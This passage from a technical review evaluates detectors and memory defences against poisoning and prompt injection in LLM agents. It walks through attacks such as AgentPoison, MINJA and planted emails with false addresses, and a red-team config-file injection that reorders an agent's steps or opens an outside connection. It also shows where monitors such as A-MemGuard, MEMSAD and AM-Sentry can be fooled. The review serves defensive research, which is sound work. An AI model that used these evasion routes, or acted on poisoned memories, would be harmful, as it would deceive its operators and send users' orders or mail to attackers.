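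The best detector trained only on normal steps, DOMINANT, reached 0.70. *SAIGuard* (2026) describes it as a reconstruction-based method for graph data. Detectors that also learned from a small number of labelled errors (5%) reached 0.80, and the best one with full labels reached 0.88. Labelled examples seem to matter a great deal, but few operators will have many examples of successful memory poisoning in their own system.

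Detection also depended on the agents' model, and was generally easier on runs from DeepSeek-R1 and harder on those from OpenAI's GPT models. For one detector based on a language model, AUROC differed by almost 0.38 between the easiest and hardest models. Detectors trained on labelled errors varied much less. Upgrading the agents' model could therefore disturb a baseline, as a new tool did in the trip planner, though Ma and colleagues didn't test a detector before and after an upgrade.

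Detectors without labelled examples were often worse at spotting errors that made the agents fail a puzzle than errors that didn't affect the outcome. A wrong step, like a believable false fact, can look reasonable by itself and still ruin the result. To detect such reasoning errors, Ma and colleagues suggest looking beyond the text, for example at the model's internal activity.

They also looked at puzzles in which one error led to others. Detectors were up to 12 percentage points better at catching errors in the middle of such a chain than at catching the same kinds of error in isolation, but slightly worse at catching the first error in the chain. If poisoned runs behave similarly, a monitor is more likely to detect the problem after the agents have started working from the false information than when one of them first accepts it.

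## Rules extracted from normal tool-call sequences

An operator who gets a high score from LumiMAS knows that a run was unusual, but not in what way. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) aims to make alarms more specific by using harmless runs to derive rules about which tool calls follow which, and under what conditions. An alarm can then show which rule a run broke.

TraceAegis needs only a log from the gateway between the agent and its tools. The log contains the name, arguments and result of each call, in order. TraceAegis doesn't need the agent's full prompts or reasoning, which operators often can't see.

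### From harmless runs to rules

A hypothetical refund agent for an online shop has four tools, which find an order, check whether the goods have come back, send the refund, and email the customer. In harmless runs, it sometimes sends the refund before the email and sometimes after.

TraceAegis would build its baseline from these runs in three steps:

1. **Recover the hierarchy.** Each tool gets a level, based on the earliest position at which it appears in any run. Finding the order is on level 1 and checking the return on level 2. Payment and email have each come third in some runs, so they share level 3, and their order doesn't matter.
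2. **Cut the runs into units.** A unit contains one tool from each level. Here the units are find, check, pay and find, check, email. Both kinds of harmless run give the same two units.
3. **Summarise the conditions.** For each unit, a language model writes down the action and the conditions that led to it, with one set of conditions per tool call. It then merges the conditions from all units with the same sequence of tools, keeping those that occur in most of them.

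Liu and colleagues illustrate the last step with an agent that refers patients to hospital departments. In one run, knee pain leads to orthopaedics, and in another, arm pain does. The merged rule is that knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics.

TraceAegis splits a new run into units in the same way and raises an alarm if any unit is missing from the baseline. Otherwise, a language model compares the conditions in the run with those in the rules.

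### Wrong order and wrong account

Suppose the refund agent finds an order, sends the money, and only then checks the return. It has gone from level 1 to level 3 and back to level 2, which never happens in the harmless runs. TraceAegis can flag this sequence without looking at the amount or the account.

In another run, the agent makes its calls in the usual order. The customer paid £40 from an account ending in 1182 and has returned the goods. But the agent has read a false note saying that the customer has changed banks, so it sends the £40 to an account ending in 7730. To catch this violation of meaning, TraceAegis needs a condition that refunds go to the account that paid.

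It's unclear whether TraceAegis would learn this condition. The paper's examples link categories that recur in many runs, such as symptoms and departments. Account numbers differ between customers, so the language model would have to describe a relation between two calls instead of listing the accounts it has seen.

The published prompt for comparing conditions is also lenient. Every set of conditions must match, but two sets match if they have at least one similar item. If the set for the payment covers both the amount and the account, the correct amount could be enough for a match even if the account is wrong. A hand-written rule that compares account numbers exactly could prevent this.

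The order rules depend on clean training data. Under the published algorithm, a single training run in which the agent paid before checking the return would put both tools on the same level, and TraceAegis would then accept them in either order. Harmless runs can weaken the rules too. If an agent checks one return and then looks up a second order for the same customer, the tools for finding orders and checking returns end up on the same level.

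### Results in two simulated workflows

Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on two simulated agents. The clinic agent takes a patient's symptoms, uses a triage tool to find suitable departments, and fetches a checklist from each. The other agent submits purchase requests for a car manufacturer. It finds the responsible division, classifies the budget as small or large, and chooses a matching submission tool. The researchers generated 1,300 harmless and 300 abnormal runs for each agent.

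They compared TraceAegis with the same language models used alone as detectors. The paper doesn't state false positive rates, but its other figures fit a test set with about 300 harmless runs per agent, which gives the approximate rates in this table:

| Agent and model | Model alone: recall | Model alone: false positives | TraceAegis: recall | TraceAegis: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, DeepSeek-V3 | 77.7% | 5% | 96.3% | 3% |
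| Clinic, GPT-OSS-120B | 77.7% | 2% | 97.0% | 8% |
| Purchasing, DeepSeek-V3 | 75.7% | 4% | 93.3% | 7% |
| Purchasing, GPT-OSS-120B | 49.0% | 2% | 93.3% | 6% |

These were the two best models. With the smaller Gemma-3-27B, TraceAegis flagged about 36% of the harmless clinic runs.

The rules greatly increased recall, but in three of the four cases they also increased false alarms. Suppose the clinic agent does 10,000 runs and 100 of them are abnormal. GPT-OSS-120B alone would catch 78 and raise about 200 false alarms, so 28% of its alarms would be correct. With TraceAegis it would catch 97 but raise about 760 false alarms, so 11% would be correct. With DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis would increase the share of correct alarms from 14% to 23%.

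False positive rates could be higher in ordinary use, because the test had no harmless surprises, such as a supplier that really had moved. In every harmless run, the user made a valid request and the tools returned the expected results.

The researchers also removed parts of the system to see which mattered. Without the hierarchy, the GPT-OSS-120B version caught only 58% of the abnormal clinic runs and flagged roughly three-quarters of the harmless ones. Whole runs often mix several departments, so the resulting rules did too. One rule combined visits to gynaecology, gastroenterology and oncology, but left the oncology visit out of one of its conditions. Removing the conditions did less damage. Recall was 92% and the false positive rate was about 14%.

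### Which faults came from poisoned content

The abnormal runs had several causes, and only some of them involved false or malicious content from outside:

| Agent and sequence of calls | Cause of the fault | Caught with DeepSeek-V3 | Caught with GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, new sequence | Improper user requests, or malicious tool results | 141 of 150 | 142 of 150 |
| Clinic, familiar sequence | Wrong departments for the symptoms | 148 of 150 | 149 of 150 |
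| Purchasing, new sequence | Improper user requests, or malicious tool results | 150 of 150 | 150 of 150 |
| Purchasing, familiar sequence | Requests sent to the wrong division on the user's instructions | 130 of 150 | 130 of 150 |

The wrong-department cases are the closest to misinformation. In the paper's example, the triage tool recommends psychiatry for back pain, which is false information that contains no command. TraceAegis caught almost all of these cases, but there are only 18 departments, and the harmless runs contain many correct matches between symptoms and departments. A false address for a bearing supplier would be harder to catch unless the harmless runs included earlier orders to that supplier.

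GPT-OSS-120B alone caught only 13 of the 150 wrong divisions, probably because a general model doesn't know how this manufacturer divides its purchasing. With rules drawn from earlier runs, it caught 130. The improvement shows why a baseline can be useful, but the wrong divisions came from users, so they are not evidence about poisoned content.

For the new sequences, the paper combines improper user requests with malicious tool results, so readers cannot calculate recall for the malicious results alone. None of the tests involved long-term memory.

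### A red team inside a company

Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis at a technology company, on an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. A red team, which attacks systems to test them, produced 140 abnormal sequences in an authorised sandbox. TraceAegis flagged 132 of them, or 94%. It also found clearly abnormal instructions in 14 of 1,087 tool results.

The agent normally works in five stages. It collects context, prepares it, retrieves and analyses code, verifies the findings by running code, and writes a report. In the attack the paper describes, the red team hid content in a code repository's configuration file, which the agent read during the third stage. One variant made the agent write the report before verifying the findings. Another replaced an ordinary link to code with a script that opened an outside connection.

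This is good evidence that TraceAegis can detect when poisoned content changes what an agent does. But the red team designed these attacks to disturb the sequence or form of calls, which is what TraceAegis checks. The paper doesn't break down the 140 cases by variant, and it gives no data on false alarms or harmless runs for this test.

### Trajectory Guard and TrajAD

Other detectors learn what a normal run looks like without writing rules. Advani's Trajectory Guard, the small recurrent network from the previous section, learns to rebuild harmless plans and to match them with their tasks. It trained on 5,752 plans and had separate tests on plans written as short commands and as structured tool calls:

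| Test set | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short commands | 90% | 86% | 0.88 |
| Structured tool calls | 95% | 93% | 0.94 |

Given the sizes of the test sets, this implies that the network wrongly flagged about 10% of the harmless plans made of short commands and 4% of those made of tool calls. On the two sets combined, its F1 score was 0.92. Used as judges, GPT-4o mini also scored 0.92 and Gemini Flash 1.5 scored 0.95. The network took 32 milliseconds per plan on a graphics processor, while the judges took more than half a second. That speed may matter more than a small difference in F1 to an operator who wants to check every plan before the agent carries it out.

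Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, instead fine-tuned a language model, Qwen3-4B, to read a whole run and identify the first wrong step. They took correct runs from five areas, including mathematics, coding and web navigation, and made more than 31,000 abnormal runs by changing one step in each and having a language model continue from there. TrajAD therefore learned from labelled faults as well as normal behaviour.

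TrajAD reached a precision of 82.9% and a recall of 82.5%, while the same model without fine-tuning had a recall of 69%. Fine-tuning made a much larger difference in finding the error, which required giving both the step and a matching description of it. The fine-tuned model succeeded in 54% of cases and the original in under 6%.

The faults were failed tasks, wasted steps, and runs that continued when they should have stopped. Some involved a false belief about the state of the task, but the researchers put that belief directly into the agent's reasoning rather than into something the agent read. A fine-tuned model might transfer to poisoned runs, but this study doesn't test that.

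Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested transfer to a new area by training a version without any runs from simulated physical tasks, then testing it on those tasks. It detected faults about as well as a version trained on all five areas, with an F1 score of 0.83 compared with 0.84, but was worse at finding the error, at 38% compared with 53%. An operator could therefore get a useful alarm in an unfamiliar area but still have to search the run for the error.

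### How the test affects the score

These detectors were tested on different datasets, so their scores don't show which is best. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, May 2026) examined how much a score depends on the way the data are used. It compared two sets of features on 605 harmless and 3,797 attacked sessions from RAS-Eval, a security benchmark. The metadata features were each tool's name, a numerical code for its arguments, and the length of its result. The content features were embeddings of the arguments and results.

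The study also compared two ways of dividing the sessions. A random split can put sessions of the same task in both the training and the test data. A task-disjoint split keeps all sessions of a task on one side. This table gives the AUROC for the same neural network in each case:

| Features | Random split | Task-disjoint split |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Content | 0.992 | 0.891 |

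If nearly all the recorded sessions of a calendar task are attacks, a detector trained and tested on a random split can score well by recognising the task from its tools and flagging every session of it, without learning anything about attacks. This shortcut fails when the test tasks are new, and metadata features then do only moderately better than guessing.

On the task-disjoint split, a simpler method based on decision trees, XGBoost, did best with the content features. It had a recall of 93% and a false positive rate of 7%. Zavrak broke down the results by type of attack only for one run of another network:

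| What the attack changed | Attacked sessions | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments and results | 527 | 87% |
| Results only | 77 | 82% |
| Arguments only | 57 | 37% |

Zavrak suggests that replacing a single value changes the embedding too little to stand out from normal variation. The April order to the false supplier address would be hard to detect for the same reason.

Even the higher figures may be too favourable, because all the attacked sessions came from one model, GLM-4-Flash, while the harmless ones came from eight. Zavrak acknowledges that the detector may partly have recognised GLM-4-Flash's style. On a collection with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, the best network from the RAS-Eval tests caught only 64% of the attacks and flagged 26% of the harmless sessions.

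*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reviews eleven evaluations, including those of TraceAegis, Trajectory Guard, TrajAD and Zavrak's detector. In the test sets that contained both normal and anomalous runs, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the runs. None of the evaluations varied that share.

The researchers then ran their own experiments, mostly with simple detectors they had built. On a synthetic benchmark, keeping the test tasks out of training made little difference. All the tasks in each area share the same tools, so a new task doesn't bring new ones. For a recurrent network that read the sequence of calls, hiding all the tool names raised the false positive rate from 4.5% to 74%, a failure similar to that of LumiMAS when a developer added a weather tool. Hiding some tool names at random during training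 largely prevented the increase.

Abbasi and colleagues found that detectors trained on the synthetic runs did no better than chance on recorded runs from another benchmark, AgentDojo, with AUROC between 0.47 and 0.52. The same designs reached 0.74 or more when trained on AgentDojo itself. The detectors had apparently learned how each benchmark was made, including its templates and recurring attack phrases. The researchers did not run TraceAegis, Trajectory Guard or TrajAD, so how those would transfer is unknown.

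A language model that needed no training on either benchmark transferred much better. It checked whether each action served the user's request, and reached an AUROC of 0.93 on AgentDojo. But when an open model did the checking, it flagged 17% of harmless runs. If 2% of runs were attacks, fewer than one in ten of its alarms would be correct.

### What explicit rules can and can't catch

If TraceAegis reports that the agent paid before checking a return, an employee can look up the return and resolve the case. If the rule is wrong, someone can correct it. An anomaly score gives the employee much less information to act on. *MENTOR* (2026) describes the permitted order of calls and the permitted arguments in formal logic. When it blocks a call, it also uses these rules to help the agent continue, by telling it which earlier step is missing or how to repair the arguments.

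This approach assumes that an agent's work is regular enough to describe with rules. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) gives some reason to think it is. It reduces agents' runs to small state machines, which show which steps can follow each other, and uses them to predict next steps and failures. Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, argue that most agents have a specific job and don't need to combine their tools in every possible way. For example, an email agent that forwards a message and then deletes it may be hiding a theft.

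This argument is weaker for a general assistant that might research a holiday and then edit a spreadsheet. Sequeira and colleagues exclude such assistants from their claim. The clinic agent and the company's vulnerability finder both had largely fixed workflows, so TraceAegis's results don't show how well it would work with a less predictable agent.

Even in a fixed workflow, an agent can act on a false fact through a permitted sequence of calls. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested a simple monitor that reacts to tool errors and badly formed calls. The monitor fired in 3.2% of 374 runs with false but well-formed values inserted, and in 3.5% of runs of the same tasks without them. The altered calls ran normally, so there were no extra errors to detect. Rules about the meaning of values might have caught some of the false ones, but this monitor had none.

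Agent-Sentry is designed to close this gap by recording where each argument came from. It first compares an action and the sources of its arguments with patterns from earlier runs. If the result is unclear, it checks sensitive values against a list of known values from trusted sources. A language model judges the remaining cases. On AgentDojo and another benchmark, Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of successful injections and allowed 95.1% of harmless runs. It isn't designed to catch attacks that change only what an agent writes, such as a false summary of an email.

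The false supplier address would be difficult for Agent-Sentry to handle too. The system traces arguments to the user's request or to earlier tool calls, but the software may have added the stored note without a tool call. The address could still reach the language model because it isn't on the list of known values. That model compares the action with the user's request, but the employee in April asked for bearings without saying where to send the order.

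## Checking stored memories against other memories

Some defences examine an agent's stored memories instead of monitoring its tool calls. They use the memory's contents to define what is normal, and treat an entry as suspect if it conflicts with related entries or differs from harmless ones on some measure. They can check an entry before the agent saves it, or later, when the agent retrieves it for a request.

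### A separate line of reasoning from each memory

A poisoned entry can look harmless by itself. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, give the example of a note about always handling urgent-looking emails first, which is reasonable until a phishing email arrives. Their defence therefore looks at what each entry would lead the agent to do:

1. The agent retrieves several memories related to the request, usually four in the tests.
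2. For each memory separately, a language model explains how it would answer the request using that memory. It then reduces the explanation to a chain of entities and relations.
3. A model acting as judge reads all the chains and writes a consensus plan based on the most common or most coherent reasoning.
4. The judge compares each chain with the plan. If a chain doesn't fit, the agent works without the memory behind it.
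5. The rejected chain goes into a separate store as a lesson. Before acting, the agent compares its own plan with the stored lessons and reconsiders if it finds a similar one.

The lessons are meant to stop errors from reinforcing themselves. An agent that acts on a poisoned memory may save the result as a successful example, which makes the same mistake more likely next time. The method considers one memory at a time, so it could still miss entries that are harmful only in combination.

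### Five notes about one supplier

Suppose an employee asks the purchasing agent to order bearings, and the agent retrieves five notes. Four are records of past orders to the supplier's usual address, and the fifth contains the false address from the web page. The chains of reasoning from the four records lead to the usual address, so the consensus plan is to send the order there. A-MemGuard drops the fifth note and saves the reasoning based on it as a lesson.

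Now suppose three of the five notes give the false address. The consensus plan is to send the order to the stranger, so A-MemGuard drops the two correct notes. It also saves the correct reasoning in the lesson store as a mistake to avoid, which steers the agent away from the right address.

Wei and colleagues assume that only a small fraction of the memory is malicious. But the comparison covers only the retrieved entries, so three false notes could form a majority of those even if the store held thousands of harmless ones. An attacker might not need to plant all three, because agents in MemoryDojo copied poisoned content into the records of later sessions. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard works against attacks that use few entries but fails once consistent forged entries become the consensus.

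The harmless notes also have to be relevant to the question. If the other four notes are about bearing sizes and delivery times, they contain no address to compare with the false one. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) argue in *When Agents Remember Too Much* that the method doesn't suit any memories that store facts, because facts don't produce comparable lines of reasoning. I think this is too strong, because several stored facts can answer the same question, as the four order records do.

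*MemShield* (Deshmukh, Das and Kiran, 2026) is designed only for the opposite case, in which at least two of the retrieved entries are poisoned. It looks for entries that share a writer, date from about the same time and have the same context label. A language model judges only the unclear cases. MemShield caught 99% of poisoned retrievals and flagged 9.6% of clean ones. At those rates, if 100 of 10,000 retrievals were poisoned, it would catch 99 and raise about 950 false alarms. Its recall fell to 47% against attackers who hid all three signs. It might also flag true notes if an employee entered several in one afternoon.

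### What A-MemGuard stopped and what it cost

Wei and colleagues tested A-MemGuard mainly against AgentPoison, the attack that uses trigger phrases. They used two agents, one that worked with electronic health records and one that answered general-knowledge questions. DPR and REALM are two methods of retrieving memories.

| Agent, model and retrieval | Attack success: before | Attack success: after | Normal accuracy: before | Normal accuracy: after |
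|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health records, GPT-4o mini, DPR | 100% | 36.2% | 83.0% | 71.3% |
| Health records, Llama 8B, DPR | 100% | 36.2% | 62.5% | 63.8% |
| Health records, GPT-4o mini, REALM | 100% | 12.8% | 76.6% | 75.1% |
| Health records, Llama 8B, REALM | 100% | 6.4% | 48.9% | 39.2% |
| Questions, GPT-4o mini, DPR | 36.0% | 23.3% | 63.0% | 76.7% |
| Questions, Llama 8B, DPR | 48.1% | 42.9% | 51.9% | 66.0% |
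| Questions, GPT-4o mini, REALM | 28.2% | 18.0% | 71.1% | 77.3% |
| Questions, Llama 8B, REALM | 53.8% | 34.4% | 59.5% | 54.2% |

The paper's abstract claims that the defence reduces attack success by over 95%. This figure applies to the retrieval stage in the health-record tests, where the rate fell from 100% to about 2% or less. The table shows success at the end of the task, which fell less. On the general questions, the end-of-task rate was higher than the retrieval rate even without a defence, so it probably includes some ordinary wrong answers.

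A-MemGuard also reduced the success of MINJA. In this attack, an ordinary user with no direct access to the agent's memory asks questions that contain a false link, for example between two patients' records, and the agent saves its misled answers as examples for later. On exam questions, A-MemGuard cut the attack's success rate from about 67% to 26% with GPT-4o mini, and from 66% to 23% with Llama.

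The test closest to plain misinformation used a group of agents that had received false information. A-MemGuard raised the share of completed tasks from 80% to 95%. A much simpler filter, which removes text to which a language model assigns low probability, reached 90%.

Retrieving more memories made the comparison more reliable. In the health-record test with Llama and DPR, attacks succeeded 42% of the time with two retrieved memories and 4% with eight. When only two memories are retrieved and they disagree, there is no majority to show which is wrong. Removing the lesson store from the same system raised attack success only from 36% to 41% but reduced accuracy from 64% to 38%, so at least in this test, the lessons helped the agent's ordinary work more than its security.

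Wei and colleagues also tried replacing the judge with simpler measures. One turned each chain into a vector and flagged chains far from the average. Its results were erratic, with attack success of 92% at the loosest threshold, 72% at a middle one and 100% at the strictest. Another grouped similar chains and flagged those that fit no group. It could keep out all poison at the retrieval stage, but accuracy then fell to between 38% and 42%.

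To explain why comparing chains works, the study extracted relations between entities from harmless and malicious records and found that the two sets overlapped by less than 1%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a relation includes particular names and objects, so two sets of harmless records might overlap just as little. The study doesn't report that comparison.

A-MemGuard roughly doubled the text that the models processed, from about 3,600 to 7,800 tokens. Wei and colleagues also measured accuracy on normal work, which fell only slightly in most of their tests. They did not report how many harmless memories A-MemGuard rejected, but two later studies did. *MAFIA* (2026) ran the official code on health-record memories and found that it flagged 72% to 81% of the retrieved poisoned entries but also 41% to 48% of the harmless entries. Ahad and colleagues found that it caught 7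 of 14 poisoned entries and blocked 8 of 10 harmless ones, though that sample is tiny.

These findings don't necessarily contradict the accuracy results. An agent can lose a useful memory and still answer correctly from its remaining memories or the model's existing knowledge. It is more likely to fail when the lost memory was the only source of a fact, such as a supplier's current address.

### Entries too close to users' questions

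*MEMSAD* (Gowda, 2026) checks an entry before the agent saves it. It flags entries that are unusually close to questions users have recently asked, whereas other anomaly detectors usually look for items far from normal examples. Attackers have a reason to make a poisoned entry resemble the requests they want to influence, because the entry has no effect unless the agent retrieves it.

MEMSAD turns the new entry and each recent question into vectors and measures their cosine similarity. The entry's score is

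*s* = ½ × (highest similarity) + ½ × (average similarity).

It calculates the same score for a set of harmless reference entries and takes the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of those scores. It rejects the new entry if *s* > *μ* + *κσ*, where *κ* sets how strict the check is. The main tests used *κ* = 2.

For example, an entry might have similarities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 with three recent questions. The highest is 0.9 and the average is 0.5, so its score is 0.7. If the harmless entries have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the threshold is 0.6 and MEMSAD rejects the entry.

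MEMSAD's formal guarantee has two parts. The first relies on using the same similarity measure for detection and retrieval. If an attacker shifts an entry's vector slightly to lower its highest similarity, the agent also becomes less likely to retrieve the entry. This holds strictly only for the highest similarity. MEMSAD uses an averaged score, for which the guarantee needs a further assumption.

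The second part is a condition that guarantees detection. MEMSAD should always flag a poisoned entry if its similarity to the question it targets exceeds that of the closest harmless reference entry by more than *κσ* + *η*, where *η* is the possible error in estimating the threshold. The proof assumes that the targeted question is already among the recent ones and fairly typical of them, and that the calibration set contains only harmless entries. The guarantee covers continuous shifts of an entry's vector but not every change of wording.

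The proof also seems to have a gap. It assumes that the closest harmless entry has a similarity near the alarm threshold, which may be false if none of the reference entries concern the targeted subject. Suppose the threshold is 0.45, the closest harmless entry has a similarity of 0.10 and the poisoned entry has 0.40. With *κσ* + *η* at 0.20, the difference of 0.30 satisfies the condition, but the poisoned entry's highest similarity is still below the threshold. An operator shouldn't rely on the guarantee for subjects that are new to the memory.

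In the main tests, MEMSAD raised no false alarms but missed many attacks:

| Attack | How the poison gets in | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison, ordinary question history | Direct write access | 0% | 0% |
| AgentPoison, history includes the trigger | Direct write access | 100% | 0% |
| MINJA | User queries | 40% | 0% |
| InjecMEM | A single interaction | 20% | 0% |

The two results for AgentPoison differ because its entries resemble questions that contain the attacker's trigger. MEMSAD can measure this resemblance only if its history includes such questions, and an operator who doesn't know the trigger would have them only after someone had started using it. InjecMEM plants broadly worded entries meant to match many requests. The recall figures are based on 5 to 15 poisoned entries per attack, and recall for MINJA was 80% or higher in some of Gowda's other tests.

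The test used more harmless entries, with 20 trials of 1,000 each, but these were synthetic notes on mixed subjects such as reminders, calendar events and preferences. A purchasing agent's users mostly ask about purchases, and its useful notes are about purchases too, so those notes would also be close to the questions. Calibrating on them would raise the threshold and make poison harder to separate. In any case, a note with a false supplier address would get about the same score as one with the true address.

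Gowda varied the threshold on a smaller memory of 200 entries. With *κ* = 1, MEMSAD caught all the MINJA entries and 80% of the InjecMEM entries but rejected up to 10% of the harmless ones. With *κ* = 3, it rejected no harmless entries but caught only 80% of the MINJA entries and none of the InjecMEM entries.

The study's main result is perfect detection with no false alarms, achieved by combining MEMSAD with two other checks. One compares entries with fixed sample questions. The other looks for a watermark, a hidden statistical mark that the operator adds to every legitimate entry. Gowda credits MEMSAD with the perfect result against MINJA, but that can't be right if MEMSAD alone caught 40% and the sample questions 7%. The watermark must have caught most of the rest. Gowda acknowledges that the watermark fails when an agent's automatic saving bypasses the operator's control, and MINJA depends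 on automatic saving.

### Trust scores for health records

Faizan proposed scoring entries by their source and wording but did not measure how well this worked. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea on agents that answer questions about patients' health records. The system gave each new entry a trust score from 0 to 1 and saved it only if the score was high enough. It gradually lowered the scores of stored entries as they aged.

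The score combined several checks. A guard model assessed whether the agent's code was safe and relevant to the question. The system also looked for known signs of poisoning and compared the agent's answer with the correct one in the dataset. A hospital's live system would not have the correct answers in advance, so this test gave the defence an advantage.

Each of the two runs used a different model as both agent and guard. With GPT-4o mini, the system scored 23 entries between 0 and 0.4 and rejected them all. This kept any harmful entries out of memory, along with any useful ones, so the agent could not learn from experience.

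With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the system evaluated 151 entries and accepted 82, all with a perfect score of 1.0. Of the accepted entries, 54 (about two-thirds) were malicious. The 69 rejected entries scored between 0.28 and 0.40.

Sunil and colleagues conclude that operators need to calibrate the trust threshold carefully, because a strict threshold rejects useful entries and a loose one admits poison. But their runs compare two models, not two thresholds. In the second run, all 54 poisoned entries that were saved had the highest possible score, so any threshold that rejected them would also have rejected the 28 harmless ones. A better threshold helps only if poisoned entries usually score lower than harmless ones.

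The same study suggests that legitimate records already in memory can be a defence. Sunil and colleagues ran MINJA on one pair of patients and one question, worded 50 ways. The attack succeeded 62% of the time with GPT-4o mini and 53% with Llama 8B when the memory started empty. Success fell to 6.67% and 0% when it started with six harmless entries, two of them about the targeted patient.

The reason was different for each model. With GPT-4o mini, the injection rate fell from 100% to about 27%. With Llama, it stayed near 100%, but the model followed the correct examples anyway. Older harmless conversations also reduced attack success in MemoryDojo, even though they were about unrelated subjects.

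The protection weakened when the agent retrieved more entries. In a version with more attack messages, raising the number of retrieved entries from three to ten increased attack success from 6% to 38% for GPT-4o mini and from 0% to 27% for Llama. A-MemGuard had the opposite result, with more memories giving its judge a better basis for comparison. Without such a check, retrieving more memories mostly increases the chance that poisoned ones enter the context.

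Sunil and colleagues expect attacks to be much harder in a hospital with millions of records, but they tested only six records. Gowda's results partly support this expectation. Agents retrieved MINJA's poison for 70% of the targeted questions with 50 entries in memory, and 14% with 1,000. But the rate was 58% in another collection of 1,000 entries that included passages from a real question-answering dataset. The number of harmless records seems to matter less than whether they answer the same questions as the poison.

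### Emails that change a colleague's address

MINJA's attacker is a user of the agent. Torres and colleagues instead tested poisoned emails and calendar invitations, which a personal assistant reads through its tools. In one example, an email gives a false new address for a colleague. The assistant remembers the address and later sends mail meant for the colleague to the attacker.

They tried 16 such scenarios on five memory systems, including A-MEM, Mem0 and Letta, with four models. The assistants saved the poisoned content about 98% of the time, and it changed their later behaviour in about 60% of tests. Prompt-injection detectors helped little against the politely worded versions, which give the weak signals described earlier. PromptArmor caught 85% of the versions with explicit orders but only 6% of the polite ones.

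Their defence, AM-Sentry, has a saving policy and a separate screen at retrieval. The saving policy has three levels:

- **Level 1** asks a language model whether the entry might be useful later.
- **Level 2** has the model score the entry's origin, trustworthiness, type and usefulness, and combines these scores with fixed formulas.
- **Level 3** uses a checklist of seven items, including the harm the entry could do, its source and whether it contradicts other memories. A low score on potential harm leads to immediate rejection. A second model then looks for signs that the entry manipulated the first.

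The formulas for the second level show how a policy can stop commands but let false facts through. This level calculates an entry's usefulness as 0.6 × utility + 0.4 × trust, and its vulnerability as type × (1 − origin). It saves the entry if usefulness is above 0.4 and vulnerability is below 0.6.

If the false supplier address arrives in an untrusted email, its trust score is 0. Its utility is 1 because the agent needs an address to place orders, so its usefulness is 0.6. An untrusted email has an origin score of 0.2, and the type score is 0.1 for contact information and 1 for an instruction. The address's vulnerability is 0.1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.08, and the policy saves it. An instruction from the same sender would have a vulnerability of 0.8, so the policy would reject it.

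The third level should do better in this case, because it checks whether an entry could redirect communications. In the tests, it reduced the share of poison that was saved to an average of 15% with GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With Llama 3.1 8B, 77% was still saved.

The retrieval screen drops memories that are irrelevant to the request, give orders without a trusted source, make unverifiable claims from an untrusted source, or contradict trusted information. When the screen was combined with the strictest saving policy, average attack success fell below 12% for the first three models and to 20% for Llama. The screen therefore made up for much of what Llama had wrongly saved.

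To measure how much the defences impaired normal use, Torres and colleagues simulated five working days of emails, meetings and calendar events, then tested what the assistants remembered and whether they chose the right tools. In the detailed results for A-MEM, the strictest policy or the screen lowered an answer-similarity score, which runs from 0 to 1, by 0.01 to 0.04 with three of the models. The accuracy of tool calls barely fell, and with GPT-5.4-mini it generally rose as the policy became stricter. With Llama, the losses began at the first level because the model blocked many legitimate entries.

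This is a good trade-off for the three stronger models, but the test may underestimate the harm from wrongly rejecting entries. An entry that the policy wrongly rejects lowers the score only if a later question depends on it, and five days leave little time for that. The attackers also knew nothing about the defence, and Torres and colleagues acknowledge choosing the weights in their formulas by intuition.

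### Checking once or checking every time

Checking a memory when it is written can stop poison before it influences anything or is copied. It also takes less computation for memories that the agent uses often, because A-MemGuard has to run its comparison for every request. Gowda estimates that MEMSAD together with the watermark takes about 2 milliseconds per new entry and adds no delay at retrieval.

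Sources are also easier to judge at this stage, because the software still has a record of whether the text came from an employee or a web page. By retrieval, the agent may have summarised that page several times. *MemLineage* (2026) points out that retrieval filters that check only the text depend on the poison being visible there, but a summary of a poisoned page can look like any other summary. It instead attaches a signed trust label to each entry and records which earlier entries that entry came from.

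When an entry is checked early, nobody yet knows what it will influence. A note about prioritizing urgent emails becomes dangerous when a phishing email arrives, and only a check at retrieval can examine the two together. That check can also use entries added to the memory in the meantime.

If a write-time check wrongly rejects a useful entry, the agent loses it unless the system quarantines rejected entries. A retrieval-time check can leave an entry out of one task and still allow it in the next, although A-MemGuard's lessons may carry a wrong decision into later tasks.

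Filtering memories both when they are written and when they are retrieved helps most if the two filters use different evidence. In Sunil and colleagues' second run, the system could filter again at retrieval, but it used the scores assigned at writing. All 54 poisoned entries still had scores of 1.0, so they would have passed.

### When the supplier really has moved

Suppose the bearing supplier moves and announces its new address by email. The agent's memory contains four orders to the old address and one note with the new one. For A-MemGuard, this is the same as the earlier example with one poisoned note, so it would probably drop the true address and save a lesson against it. That lesson could make the agent reconsider using the new address even after correct notes became the majority.

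There may be only one note about a new supplier, and *MemForm* (2026) points out that consensus is undefined for a single record. Its adapted version of A-MemGuard skips the check in that case, so it would not catch a false address for that supplier.

Comparing the memory with the model's own knowledge doesn't solve this. *SMSR* (2026) tested a check that generates one answer with the retrieved memories and one without, and uses the answer without them if the two disagree. With this check, only 3.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 8.0% for the study's own defence, which has a formal guarantee. But the questions were about a company's internal policies, which the model could not know, so the check always flagged the poisoned answers. It would presumably flag correct answers about those policies too.

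The other methods treat the new address differently:

| Defence | Likely treatment of a true new address |
|---|---|
| MEMSAD | Accepts or rejects it according to how closely it resembles recent questions, whether or not it is true |
| Sunil and colleagues' trust score | Depends on the guard model; once saved, the new address starts with more trust than equally rated older entries |
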